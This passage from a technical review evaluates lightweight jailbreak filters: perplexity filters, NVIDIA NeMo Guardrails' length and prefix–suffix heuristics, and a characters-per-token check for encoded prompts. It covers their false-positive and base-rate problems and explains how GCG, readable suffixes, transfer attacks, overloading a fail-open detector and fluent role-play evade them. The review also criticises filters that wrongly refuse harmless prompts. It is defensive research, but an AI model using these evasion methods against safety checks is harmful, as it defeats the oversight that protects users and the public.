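| Korean | 0% |
| Chinese | 0% |

The paper describes these rates as relatively low, especially for languages with simple word forms. That description is generous, since the filter rejects more than a third of requests in French. If 5% of a service's prompts were in French and the filter rejected them at this rate, false positives on French prompts alone would equal 1.9% of all traffic, nearly twenty times the filter's nominal rate.

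Word forms also explain the pattern poorly. Russian has complex word forms and a rejection rate of 1%, while French, German and Spanish have simpler ones and rates above 25%. The languages divide much more neatly by script. Apart from English, every language written in the Latin alphabet has a rate of at least 17%, and every language in another script is at or below 1%.

The tokenizer is a likely cause. Boreiko and colleagues used Llama 2's, which suits English best. It tends to split words in other European languages into fragments that rarely follow one another in English text. It splits Chinese, Japanese and Korean largely into single characters or parts of characters, and the same few combinations recur constantly. If this explanation is right, the 0% for Chinese may mean that the filter hardly ever flags anything in Chinese, including attacks. Boreiko and colleagues don't report how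 well it detects adversarial suffixes written in those scripts.

### Tests on newer models

Later studies have found the same contrast between attacks designed without regard to the filter and attacks that produce predictable text. *LatentBreak* tested a filter that slides a ten-token window along the prompt. At the threshold used, the filter flagged three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%), so the false-positive rate is only a rough estimate.

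*LatentBreak* tested a perplexity filter on thirteen open models. The filter cut GCG's success rate to zero on every model, and on Qwen2.5 7B it cut the success rate of an unadapted version of PRS from 94.3% to 2.5%. The paper's own attack replaces words in the request with near-synonyms, and its success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 54.7% to 54.1%. This attack needs access to the target model's internal workings. It doesn't explicitly minimise perplexity, and the paper suggests that adding such a goal could help it evade filters even more often.

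Without a filter, the suffix attacks on gpt-oss-20b never succeeded, and the synonym attack succeeded only 10.7% of the time. The filter reduced that to 9.4%, so almost all of the resistance came from the model's own training.

Windowing still helps against attackers who haven't prepared for it. *LatentBreak* found that its filter cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna 13B from 66.0% to 18.9%, because the long rewritten prompts contained a few odd stretches. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a GPT-2 perplexity filter left PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B unchanged at 57%. It also had no effect on the success rates of two other attacks that use language models to write their prompts (76% and 45%). None of these attacks had been adapted to the filter.

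*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports a similar split for Llama 3.1 8B. When the filter removed the 20% of attack prompts with the highest perplexity instead of the top 10%, the number of working GCG prompts left fell from 140 to 61, while the numbers for three attacks that write readable text hardly changed. The cut-offs were based on the attack prompts, not on innocent ones, so the study doesn't show how such a filter would affect ordinary users.

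In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) returned to the combined objective that had failed in 2023. Their attack minimises the sum of the original target loss, the prompt's perplexity and the likelihood that a guard model will flag the prompt. GCG chooses replacement tokens by their expected effect on the target model, so most of its candidates are unreadable. The new attack takes candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides, so it searches among mostly readable prompts from the start.

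They report that the attack had the highest success rate of those they compared, and that perplexity filters and guard models both detected it less often. They also confirm part of the 2023 finding, reporting that earlier attempts to force readability during the search often failed against well-protected models. But their perplexity filter scores the whole prompt, so the test does not show how the attack would do against a windowed one.

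### Whether a costlier attack counts as security

The two main studies also disagree about how much it matters that a filter makes attacks require more resources. Jain and colleagues think this has value. They point out that commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to hidden parameters, even though an attacker with full access might defeat these systems.

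Boreiko and colleagues argue that a filter based on a language model's perplexity gives a false sense of robustness. They call this "security by obscurity", a phrase that usually refers to keeping a system's design secret but here means that the attack takes so much computation that testers miss the filter's weakness. Researchers with a fixed computing budget stop before they find the jailbreaks, report a low success rate and conclude that the defence works. If the filter takes almost no computation to check, they can run the attack to the end. Boreiko and colleagues ran into this problem themselves when they had to cut short their attack on the Llama 2 filter.

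This is a good reason to prefer filters that need little computation in research, but forcing attackers to do more computation can still be a useful defence. A cipher with a 128-bit key, for example, is secure because an attacker may have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. The value of the defence depends on how much computation it adds and whether attackers can avoid it.

Perplexity filters produce only a small measured increase in the computation an attack needs. At a sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for a data-centre graphics processor, the median attack would take about 6 minutes without a filter, 9 minutes with the pair-counting filter and 39 minutes with the Llama 2 filter. The Llama 2 filter's sevenfold increase is equivalent to adding fewer than three bits to a cipher's key.

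Attackers can also avoid much of the computation by searching for prompts on a small, free model and using them on other models. Boreiko and colleagues built prompts on Llama 2 7B under different perplexity thresholds and tried them on larger models, including GPT-4o. Success remained high on most of those models whatever the threshold. Kim and colleagues argue for testing defences against attackers with full access because attacks built on one model often work on others.

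Operation counts also leave out some of the effort and shortcuts involved in an attack. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would count as zero operations. PRS and AutoDAN both start from templates that people wrote in advance, so the counts understate the effort for whoever writes the first template and overstate it for everyone who copies it. The researchers expect developers to patch widely shared templates, which would limit how much effort copying saves.

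People can also write jailbreaks without automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes in which people typed attacks into a web page, and they describe human attackers as often the most effective. A filter that makes each step of a search take seven times as much computation doesn't slow these attackers down.

No one has established the minimum computation needed to get past a perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues listed this among their open questions, and without such a minimum, any measured amount reflects only the best search method available at the time. Those methods have improved considerably. *TROPT* (2026) describes automated text search as a common tool for security testing. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search methods that raised attack success against an OpenAI safety model from under 50% to up to 80% with the same computation.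 The agents didn't have to keep perplexity low, so their methods still need testing against a strict windowed filter.

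## The perplexity heuristics shipped in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to applications built on language models. It includes two perplexity checks, which developers can turn on with a few lines of configuration. NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a fast, low-cost alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. If either check flags a prompt, the user gets a stock apology and the application doesn't call its language model.

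### How the checks work

The length check, which NVIDIA calls Length per Perplexity, divides the length of a prompt by its perplexity under GPT-2 Large:

score = length / perplexity

The check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags any prompt that scores above 89.79. If length means characters, it flags a 3,000-character role-play scenario with a perplexity of 20, which scores 150, and passes a 60-character question with a perplexity of 40, which scores 1.5.

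NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports an average score of 89.79 for a set of jailbreaks from public collections, including AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. The innocent prompts came from the same collections, plus 1,000 from the Dolly instruction dataset. On this data, the check catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of innocent prompts.

| Score | Jailbreaks | Innocent prompts |
|---|---|---|
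| 25% score below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| 50% score below | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75% score below | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The average is an odd threshold because a few very high scores pull it far above the median, leaving more than two-thirds of the jailbreaks below it. No other threshold works well either. At 18.78, the check would catch between half and three-quarters of the jailbreaks and flag a quarter of the harmless prompts. A threshold high enough to pass every harmless prompt would also pass every jailbreak, because a harmless prompt has the highest score.

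NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand and found that some were mislabelled, so the true false-positive rate is probably a little below 7.44%. Many others were "system-like prompts", instructions that set how a model should behave. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for applications that answer simple questions or look up documents.

The prefix–suffix check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It examines only prompts of more than 20 words, which spares the short chat messages that had high perplexities in Alon and Kamfonas's data. Scoring the ends separately prevents a long, ordinary request from diluting a strange suffix, but a strange passage in the middle goes unscored. NVIDIA counts words by the spaces between them, so a long prompt in Chinese or Japanese could count as too short to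 examine.

NVIDIA reports that this check catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of innocent prompts. The threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the 49 detections follow automatically. A fairer estimate uses a new prompt from the same source. The 50 sorted scores leave 51 gaps, counting the two ends, and the new prompt's score is equally likely to fall in any of them. The check misses the prompt if its score falls in the lowest two, so the expected detection rate is 49/51, or about 96%. With so few prompts, a true rate of 91% would also be plausible.

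Reusing the prompts therefore inflated the result by only a few percentage points. More seriously, NVIDIA reports no test against attackers who adapted their suffixes to the check. The 0.04% rate is also uncertain, because it would represent only four prompts if the data held about 10,000 innocent ones, roughly the size of ToxicChat.

### Opposite pictures of a jailbreak

NVIDIA introduces both checks by saying that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity. That is true of GCG prompts, but in the length check a higher perplexity *lowers* the score. A 250-character GCG prompt with a perplexity of 1,700 scores about 0.15, lower than the scores of at least three-quarters of the innocent prompts. The length check flags long, fluent text, such as an elaborate role-play, and the prefix–suffix check flags gibberish.

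Running the two checks together makes sense because each covers attacks that the other would miss, but a wide range of prompts can still pass both. Most of the hand-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas examined had a perplexity between 20 and 60. A 2,500-character jailbreak with a perplexity of 20 has a length-to-perplexity ratio of 125, which is high enough to be flagged, but at a perplexity of 60 the ratio is only 42, which is too low. The prefix–suffix check wouldn't flag the higher-perplexity prompt either, unless its opening or closing words had about thirty times the perplexity of the rest.

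An attacker facing a default installation also has full access, in the sense used for the other detectors, because the thresholds and the scoring model are public. Getting past the length check takes no automated search, since shorter or slightly less predictable text scores lower. A jailbreak can still work after such edits. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of ChatGPT that had begun to resist widely shared jailbreaks. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised the success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Operators can choose their own thresholds, but the score table suggests that no threshold would work well for the length check.

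### How long jailbreaks and ordinary prompts are

Shen and colleagues also measured the length of 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. These averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as the ordinary prompts from the same sources. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports an average of 677 tokens for human-written jailbreaks, compared with 15 for the bare forbidden questions. GCG prompts are much shorter because the attack adds only a fixed-length suffix to the question.

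The factor of 1.5 understates the contrast with casual chat. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompts from such forums don't represent how people normally talk to a chatbot. People share a prompt because it took some effort to write. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that user messages in real conversations average 70 tokens in the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection and 296 in its own. The standard deviation in WildChat is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the average, so a minority of messages must be extremely long.

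In other settings, the typical jailbreak is *shorter* than the typical prompt. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The average prompt there grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and requests about code routinely exceed 20,000. These long prompts contain codebases, documents, transcripts and earlier conversation.

The length check would wrongly flag nearly all such prompts. Six thousand tokens of English come to roughly 27,000 characters, which puts the score above the threshold unless the perplexity exceeds 300, and fluent documents usually have far lower perplexity. Checking only the user's latest message would avoid part of this problem, but not when the user pastes in a report. NVIDIA's 7.44% comes largely from older and shorter prompts, so it is a poor guide to how the check would perform in a service whose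 users work with long documents.

### Documented limits

NVIDIA designed both checks for English only and warns of "significantly more false positives" on other text, including code, but gives no rates. In WildChat, 53% of user messages were in English. The test data could hardly have revealed the problem, since ToxicChat is over 99% English and Dolly is entirely English. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, also calibrated mainly on English, did badly on French and several other European languages.

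The warning makes sense for the prefix–suffix check because GPT-2 assigns high perplexity to code and foreign words. The length check should be less likely to flag such text, since higher perplexity lowers its score. The warning may still apply to it because long code files are repetitive, and repetition makes text predictable. Scripts that GPT-2 splits into fragments of characters may have a similar effect, because the first fragment often makes the next one predictable.

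The checks can also noticeably delay the start of a chatbot's answer when they run on a CPU. NVIDIA timed them on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. When run as a separate server, the recommended setup for production, they took an average of 2.1 seconds on a CPU and 0.1 seconds on a GPU.

If the detector crashes, times out or returns an error, NeMo Guardrails lets the prompt through. It logs the failure but returns no error to the application, so protection can disappear without anyone noticing. Many operators would reasonably prefer the risk of letting a jailbreak through to blocking every user during an outage. But an attacker who can overload the detector can then bypass it. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the detector and to add checks that don't depend on an outside service.

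### When attacks are rare

A 7.44% false-positive rate may sound tolerable next to a 31.19% detection rate. Whether it is depends on the base rate. If *b* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. The length check catches 312 attacks but also refuses about 74,300 of the 999,000 innocent prompts, or about 238 for every attack it catches. Its precision is therefore 0.4%. Even if it caught all 1,000 attacks with the same number of false positives, its precision would be only 1.3%.

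The prefix–suffix check flags about 400 benign prompts. If all 1,000 attacks are GCG-style and it catches 98% of them, as it did in NVIDIA's data, its precision is 71%. If ten of the attacks are GCG-style and it misses the other 990, its precision falls to 2.4% and it stops about 1% of all attacks.

The lower figure is probably closer to real use. Piet and colleagues excluded automated attacks such as GCG from their study because they are less common, are expensive to run and require expertise. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in their data were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

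Intrusion detection has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that records a million events a day, including two break-ins that leave ten records each. Only one record in 50,000 is evidence of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection rate does.

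In the longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he also cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A jailbreak filter that refuses prompts automatically doesn't need an operator to stay alert, but its false alarms block users' harmless prompts.

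### Base rates in real traffic

There are few measurements of how often people try to jailbreak chatbots, and the best public ones come from free demos. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 1.75% of 10,166 opening messages to a Vicuna demo as jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, found 226 labelled jailbreaks (2.2%) in a copy of the dataset with 10,164 entries, but thought the real number was slightly lower.

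In WildChat, seven well-known jailbreak prompts appear 9,845 times in about 1.04 million conversations. That is about 0.9% of conversations if each use was in a different one, not counting other jailbreaks. At most 1,297 of roughly 205,000 users sent these seven prompts.

Paid services probably see a smaller share. WildChat and the Vicuna demo didn't identify their users, which makes such sites attractive to people who expect a ban elsewhere. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, treat one attack in a thousand as realistic for detectors of prompt injection, a related attack that tries to override an application's instructions. The share may be lower still for the most dangerous subjects. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, so the attacks it caught made up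 at most one exchange in 2,000.

The table shows the precision of NVIDIA's checks at three base rates, using the published detection and false-positive rates.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Length check | Prefix–suffix check, all attacks GCG-style | Prefix–suffix check, 1% of attacks GCG-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | 7.0% | 98% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 71% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 20% | 0.2% |

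Much better detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that the precision of their strongest trained detector falls from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

Precision also depends on the kind of innocent traffic a service receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary agent activity but 38.7% of innocent activity chosen to resemble an attack. The length check is similarly prone to flagging long but innocent instructions and documents, so its precision could differ greatly between two services with the same base rate.

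### What a false positive costs

A refusal by the filter is harder to get around than one by the model. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes rephrase a request the model has declined, whereas a prompt blocked by the filter never reaches the model. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the user sees only "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." Someone who had pasted in a long report could not tell that its length and fluency had caused the refusal.

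Galinkin and Sablotny, who work at NVIDIA, write that false positives can severely damage a system's usability. Piet and colleagues want a detector's false-positive rate to be "exceptionally low" and test theirs at 0.1%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured the false-positive rates of three trained detectors and found 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. It used different innocent prompts from NVIDIA's, so these rates are only roughly comparable with NVIDIA's 7.44%.

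The benefit is also smaller than the count of blocked attacks, since the model would have refused some of them anyway. In WildChat, about 52% of the uses of the seven jailbreaks produced an answer that an automatic classifier judged toxic. If half of the attacks that the length check catches would have worked, the check refuses nearly 480 innocent prompts for each harmful answer it prevents.

An operator doesn't have to act on every flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless, and proposes that operators wait before responding. An operator of a jailbreak filter could wait until the same account had triggered several flags. If flags were independent, an innocent user who sent ten prompts would have a 54% chance of triggering the length check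 at least once, but only about a 3% chance of triggering it at least three times. An attacker who sent ten jailbreaks would reach three flags about 65% of the time.

The independence assumption is probably too strong, though, because someone who summarises contracts for a living would trigger the check repeatedly. Waiting also lets the first jailbreaks through, so it doesn't help when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

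### Sending flagged prompts to a costlier check

Two-stage screening can also reduce false refusals. If a check that needs little compute flags a prompt, the application runs a second check that needs more, such as a language model that judges the user's intent. The application refuses the prompt only if both checks flag it.

Suppose the costlier check catches 95% of the attacks it sees and flags 1% of the innocent prompts, whether or not the length check has flagged them first. These rates are invented. With the same million prompts and 1,000 attacks, the results would be:

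| Design | Costly checks | Attacks stopped | Innocent prompts refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length check alone | 0 | 312 | about 74,300 | 0.4% |
| Length check, then costly check | about 74,600 | 296 | about 740 | 28% |
| Costly check on every prompt | 1,000,000 | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |

Adding the more accurate second check removes 99% of the false refusals, and screening with the length check first avoids more than 92% of the second check's runs. But the combined system stops slightly fewer attacks than the length check alone. The 688 attacks that the length check missed never reach the second check, so even a perfect second check could stop no more than 312. In general, the combined system's detection rate is the first check's rate multiplied by the share of forwarded attacks that the second check catches, so it can never exceed the first check's rate.

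The obvious remedy is to lower the length check's threshold so that it forwards more prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes this trade-off for a series of trained classifiers, where forwarding more prompts requires more computation but reduces the number of missed attacks. NVIDIA's score table implies that a length-check threshold of 12.90 would forward three-quarters of the jailbreaks, along with between a quarter and a half of the innocent prompts. Forwarding 90% of the jailbreaks would take an even lower threshold, so the length check falls well short of what a first stage needs, even against attackers who don't know about it.

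Two-stage screening works much better when the lightweight first check is itself a good detector. The small screening model in *Constitutional Classifiers++* forwarded only about a tenth of traffic, at a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. The final system replaced that model with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. That system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while an earlier generation without such a screening stage refused 0.38%.

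A strong first stage still misses some attacks. *CT0* tested a cascade that sent inputs to a slower judge only when the fast classifier's score was ambiguous, which happened for about 34% of inputs. The cascade caught 94.4% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 96.7% for the judge alone on a smaller subset, at the same false-positive rate.

The choice of low-compute check matters even more against adaptive attackers. They only have to evade one of the two checks to get past a two-stage system, and they will naturally choose the weaker one. If that check is a public formula with a public threshold, they can test drafts on their own computers until one passes, and the check that uses more compute will never examine it.

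The prefix–suffix check works better alongside a more compute-intensive check than as a filter in front of it. An application could refuse whatever the prefix–suffix check flags and have the language model judge every other prompt. This would save almost no computation, because the prefix–suffix check flags so few prompts, but attackers would have to get past both checks. By NVIDIA's figures, it would add at most about 400 false refusals per million prompts, and it would stop any unadapted suffixes that the language model would have missed.

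## Counting characters per token to catch encoded prompts

NVIDIA's checks run GPT-2 on every prompt, but counting characters per token requires no scoring model. Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog proposed this count as a filter for jailbreaks written in a cipher or an encoding.

Guard models often miss encoded prompts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, disguised 100 harmful requests in 19 ways and gave them to two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. When the disguise was a genuine cipher, neither guard blocked more than two of the 100.

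### Why encoded text breaks into short tokens

A byte-pair tokenizer trained on English text merges "t" and "h" early, then "th" and "e", so "the" gets its own token. A Caesar cipher turns "the" into "wkh", which is too rare in ordinary text to get its own token, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces. This is why the cipher more than doubled the number of tokens in the English passage described earlier.

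An independent experiment supports this explanation. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) replaced randomly chosen characters in an English essay, a few at a time. The number of characters per token fell exponentially, so the first replacements had the largest effect.

### Five encodings and four tokenizers

Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They then counted characters per token with the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

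For each tokenizer, the researchers chose the single threshold that best separated plain prompts from all the encoded ones. The thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 characters per token, and overall accuracy ranged from 99.7% to 99.9%. Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data can inflate accuracy only very slightly when there is one adjustable number and over 100,000 prompts. The researchers report that the method works on prompts as short as about three tokens.

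Reversed text was the hardest encoding to detect with every tokenizer, probably because many common letter combinations are still common when reversed. "Was" becomes "saw", for example, and "on" becomes "no".

### Comparison with perplexity

Zychlinski and Kainan also measured the perplexity of the same prompts, using small versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, but adding characters per token did.

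Encoded text can have low perplexity even though it looks like gibberish. One likely reason is that perplexity is an average per token, and an encoding spreads the text over many small tokens that each carry little information. Binary is the clearest case. If a tokenizer splits it into single digits, then once a model has picked up the pattern, only 0 and 1 are likely at most steps, so the perplexity is around 2 or less, much lower than for ordinary prose.

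The comparison is less complete than the main experiment. The paper plots the perplexity results without giving detection rates, and it doesn't test a filter that flags both unusually low and unusually high perplexity.

Counting characters per token also covers only encodings, and perplexity probably works better against adversarial suffixes. GCG builds a suffix from whole vocabulary tokens, many of them long, so the suffix can have a perplexity in the thousands but an ordinary number of characters per token.

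### Mixed text and other scripts

As with perplexity, a long prompt can hide a short strange passage unless the filter uses a sliding window. If 100 tokens of English average 4.8 characters per token and 20 tokens of cipher average 2.1, the whole prompt averages 4.35 and passes, but a five-token window inside the cipher still averages about 2.1.

Windows that short can also flag ordinary English. At GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, any five tokens totaling 14 characters or fewer count as encoded. "It is up to us" has five tokens and exactly 14 characters, including spaces. Dates and lists of numbers score even lower. An operator could use a lower threshold for windows but might miss some encoded passages. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the window with an example but don't report its false-positive rate, so their accuracy figures apply only to whole prompts.

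Chinese and Arabic caused a different problem. Ordinary text in these languages also has few characters per token, and the filter could no longer tell it from encoded English. The researchers' remedy is to run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which learned almost entirely from English. It often splits a single Chinese character across several tokens, and each fragment turns into at least one character when decoded separately. The check adds up the lengths of the separately decoded tokens and divides by the length of the original text:

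ratio = Σ length(decoded token) / length(text)

The ratio is 1 for English, whether plain or encoded. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six GPT-2 tokens, so its ratio is at least 2. The filter can therefore recognise text in such scripts and avoid flagging it. The researchers didn't study ciphers written in those scripts, citing a lack of evidence that such attacks work.

### What 99.8% accuracy means here

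The test set contained five encoded prompts for every plain one, so a filter that flagged everything would have been 83% accurate. High accuracy on such a set is weak evidence that the filter rarely flags innocent prompts.

With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.8% accurate on about 119,000 prompts (19,816 originals and five encodings of each), so it made about 240 errors. Its false-positive rate was between 0%, if every error was a missed encoding, and 1.2%, if every error was a flagged original. One table in the paper implies a total of 121,660 prompts, but the dataset that JFrog released matches the smaller figure.

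The results for individual encodings narrow this range. Each compares the 19,816 plain prompts with the same number of encoded ones. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for Base64, binary, leetspeak and the Caesar cipher, or about 159 errors in each comparison. Four such different encodings are unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so the errors are more likely to be the same 159 plain prompts wrongly flagged each time, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Accuracy on reversed text was 99.4%, or about 79 more errors, presumably reversed prompts that the filter missed. The total of about 238 errors is consistent with the overall accuracy.

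The same calculation works for the other tokenizers. The last two columns are estimates, because the published accuracies are rounded.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Overall accuracy | Plain prompts flagged (implied) | Reversed prompts missed (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

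These are good results, and three of the four false-positive rates are below the 1% limit for a filter that blocks prompts outright. But if only one prompt in a thousand were an encoded attack, most flags would still be false alarms. The filter would be about 99.2% accurate with GPT-4o's tokenizer, while a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The thresholds also depend on the test's unusual mix of prompts. A service that rarely receives encoded text would do better with a lower threshold, which would miss more encoded prompts but raise fewer false alarms.

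### Harmless text that looks encoded

The false-positive rates apply to a narrow range of prompts. About 60% of the plain prompts came from two datasets, one about the video game Dota 2 and the other about Science On a Sphere, a globe-shaped display used in museums. None of the seven datasets is devoted to code, log files or tables of data, so the plain prompts probably include few of the passwords, cryptographic keys, file hashes and encoded attachments that developers routinely paste into a chatbot.

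Roberts and colleagues measured characters per token for eight kinds of text with ten tokenizers. For most models, the ratio varied nearly tenfold and was lowest for emojis and highest for essays and Python code. Essays had about 25% more characters per token than scientific papers. If essays average 4.8, as the plain passage did, papers average about 3.8, still well above the thresholds.

Long numbers are more likely to be mistaken for encoded text. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits them into groups of at most three digits, so even an unbroken string of digits scores barely above the threshold, and commas or spaces push it below. Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token. With either tokenizer, the filter would flag a pasted column of sales figures as encoded.

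Ordinary program code should usually pass. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) found that OpenAI's two newer tokenizers compress code better than its two older ones. Code that a program has deliberately scrambled may be flagged. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seven-character variable name that takes six tokens, while "Hello World" takes two. Some developers scramble their code to protect intellectual property. The paper also describes a harmless software package, with over 5,000 downloads a week, that language models flagged as malicious because it contained Base64-encoded code.

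European languages could cause false positives too. Gubler (2026) found in *Tokka-Bench* that Czech and Polish need 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word, depending on the tokenizer. If a word and the space after it average seven characters, these languages have 1.9 to 3.2 characters per token, a range that includes all four thresholds. The GPT-2 check may not help, because it is meant to recognise non-Latin scripts, and Czech and Polish use the Latin alphabet.

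A prompt that the filter correctly identifies as encoded may still be harmless. The guardrail paper *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) illustrates this with two requests to decode Base64, one hiding a malicious instruction and the other a greeting. Characters per token can't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a guard's block rate on encoded attacks means little unless researchers also test the guard on harmless prompts in the same encoding. This filter would flag nearly all the encoded prompts, both attacks and harmless ones.

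AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends letting encoded prompts through by default and checking the model's answers instead. It warns that trying to detect and decode every encoding would take a lot of computation and cause false positives on product codes, technical documentation and code examples. Customers with stricter requirements can block encoded text. A separate filter looks for prompts that ask for an encoded answer.

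The count could still be useful as a first stage, sending flagged prompts to a model that can decode them. Developers and others who regularly paste in encoded data would then face a short delay instead of a refusal.

### Attackers who stop using encodings

Zychlinski and Kainan made their encoded prompts by putting ordinary prompts through five standard encodings. They didn't use a collection of jailbreaks or test an adaptive attacker. The results therefore measure how well the filter recognises those encodings, not how many working attacks it would stop.

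An attacker can avoid the filter by writing in plain language, such as the role-play that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes as reading like ordinary text. The filter would flag this attack about as rarely as it flags any other English prompt. So even if it detects encodings well, it isn't a reliable jailbreak detector by the standard set out at the beginning.

If an attacker gives up the encoding, a guard model can read the prompt again. This hurts the attacker when the guard is like the two that Zhang and colleagues tested, which blocked almost nothing in cipher. It matters less if the service already has a stronger guard. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, against an Anthropic classifier that judges the prompt and the answer together. Most almost never got past it.

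Attackers can also get better answers by using plain language instead of a cipher. Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude models lost on science questions placed inside jailbreaks. The average loss across all jailbreaks was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Complex ciphers caused large losses in the weaker models, while role-play and similar methods reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model except Haiku.

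Some attackers may prefer a disguise that doesn't produce short tokens. A few of the ciphers in the same study use ordinary words as their symbols, and others use characters from foreign scripts, which the GPT-2 check could misclassify as a foreign language. However, elaborate ciphers tend to make a prompt much longer, and the models generally lost more accuracy as jailbreaks added more tokens.

Simpler disguises that keep words intact are easier for a guard model to read. Zhang and colleagues reversed the word order of each prompt, which should barely change the number of characters per token. Llama Guard 3 blocked the harmful reversed prompts at least 14 percentage points more often than the harmless ones.

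## Fluent jailbreaks that score like ordinary prompts

The simplest way to get past the filters described so far is to write normally. A fluent jailbreak might ask the model to play a character who ignores all rules, continue a story in which an expert explains something dangerous, or answer a question as a hypothetical. Innocent users also ask for villains, role-plays and hypotheticals, in the same kinds of sentences.

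After a prompt introduces a chemist, a sentence in which the chemist describes a reaction has low perplexity, whether or not the description would be dangerous. A harmful request without a story is also ordinary English. Neither kind of prompt contains an unusual stretch of text, so scoring the prompt in windows doesn't flag it either.

*Breaking the Assumptions* calls a jailbreak "semantic" if it reads as fluent text with ordinary perplexity and contains no short passage whose removal would make it harmless. The harmful content is the meaning of the whole text, which surface statistics don't measure.

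### An audit with no detections

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy published that audit in August 2026. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, some from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and some they wrote themselves. They ran the prompts against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and tested a perplexity detector with ten-token windows at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records (100 prompts × 6 models × 5 thresholds). The detector flagged none of the records, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks.

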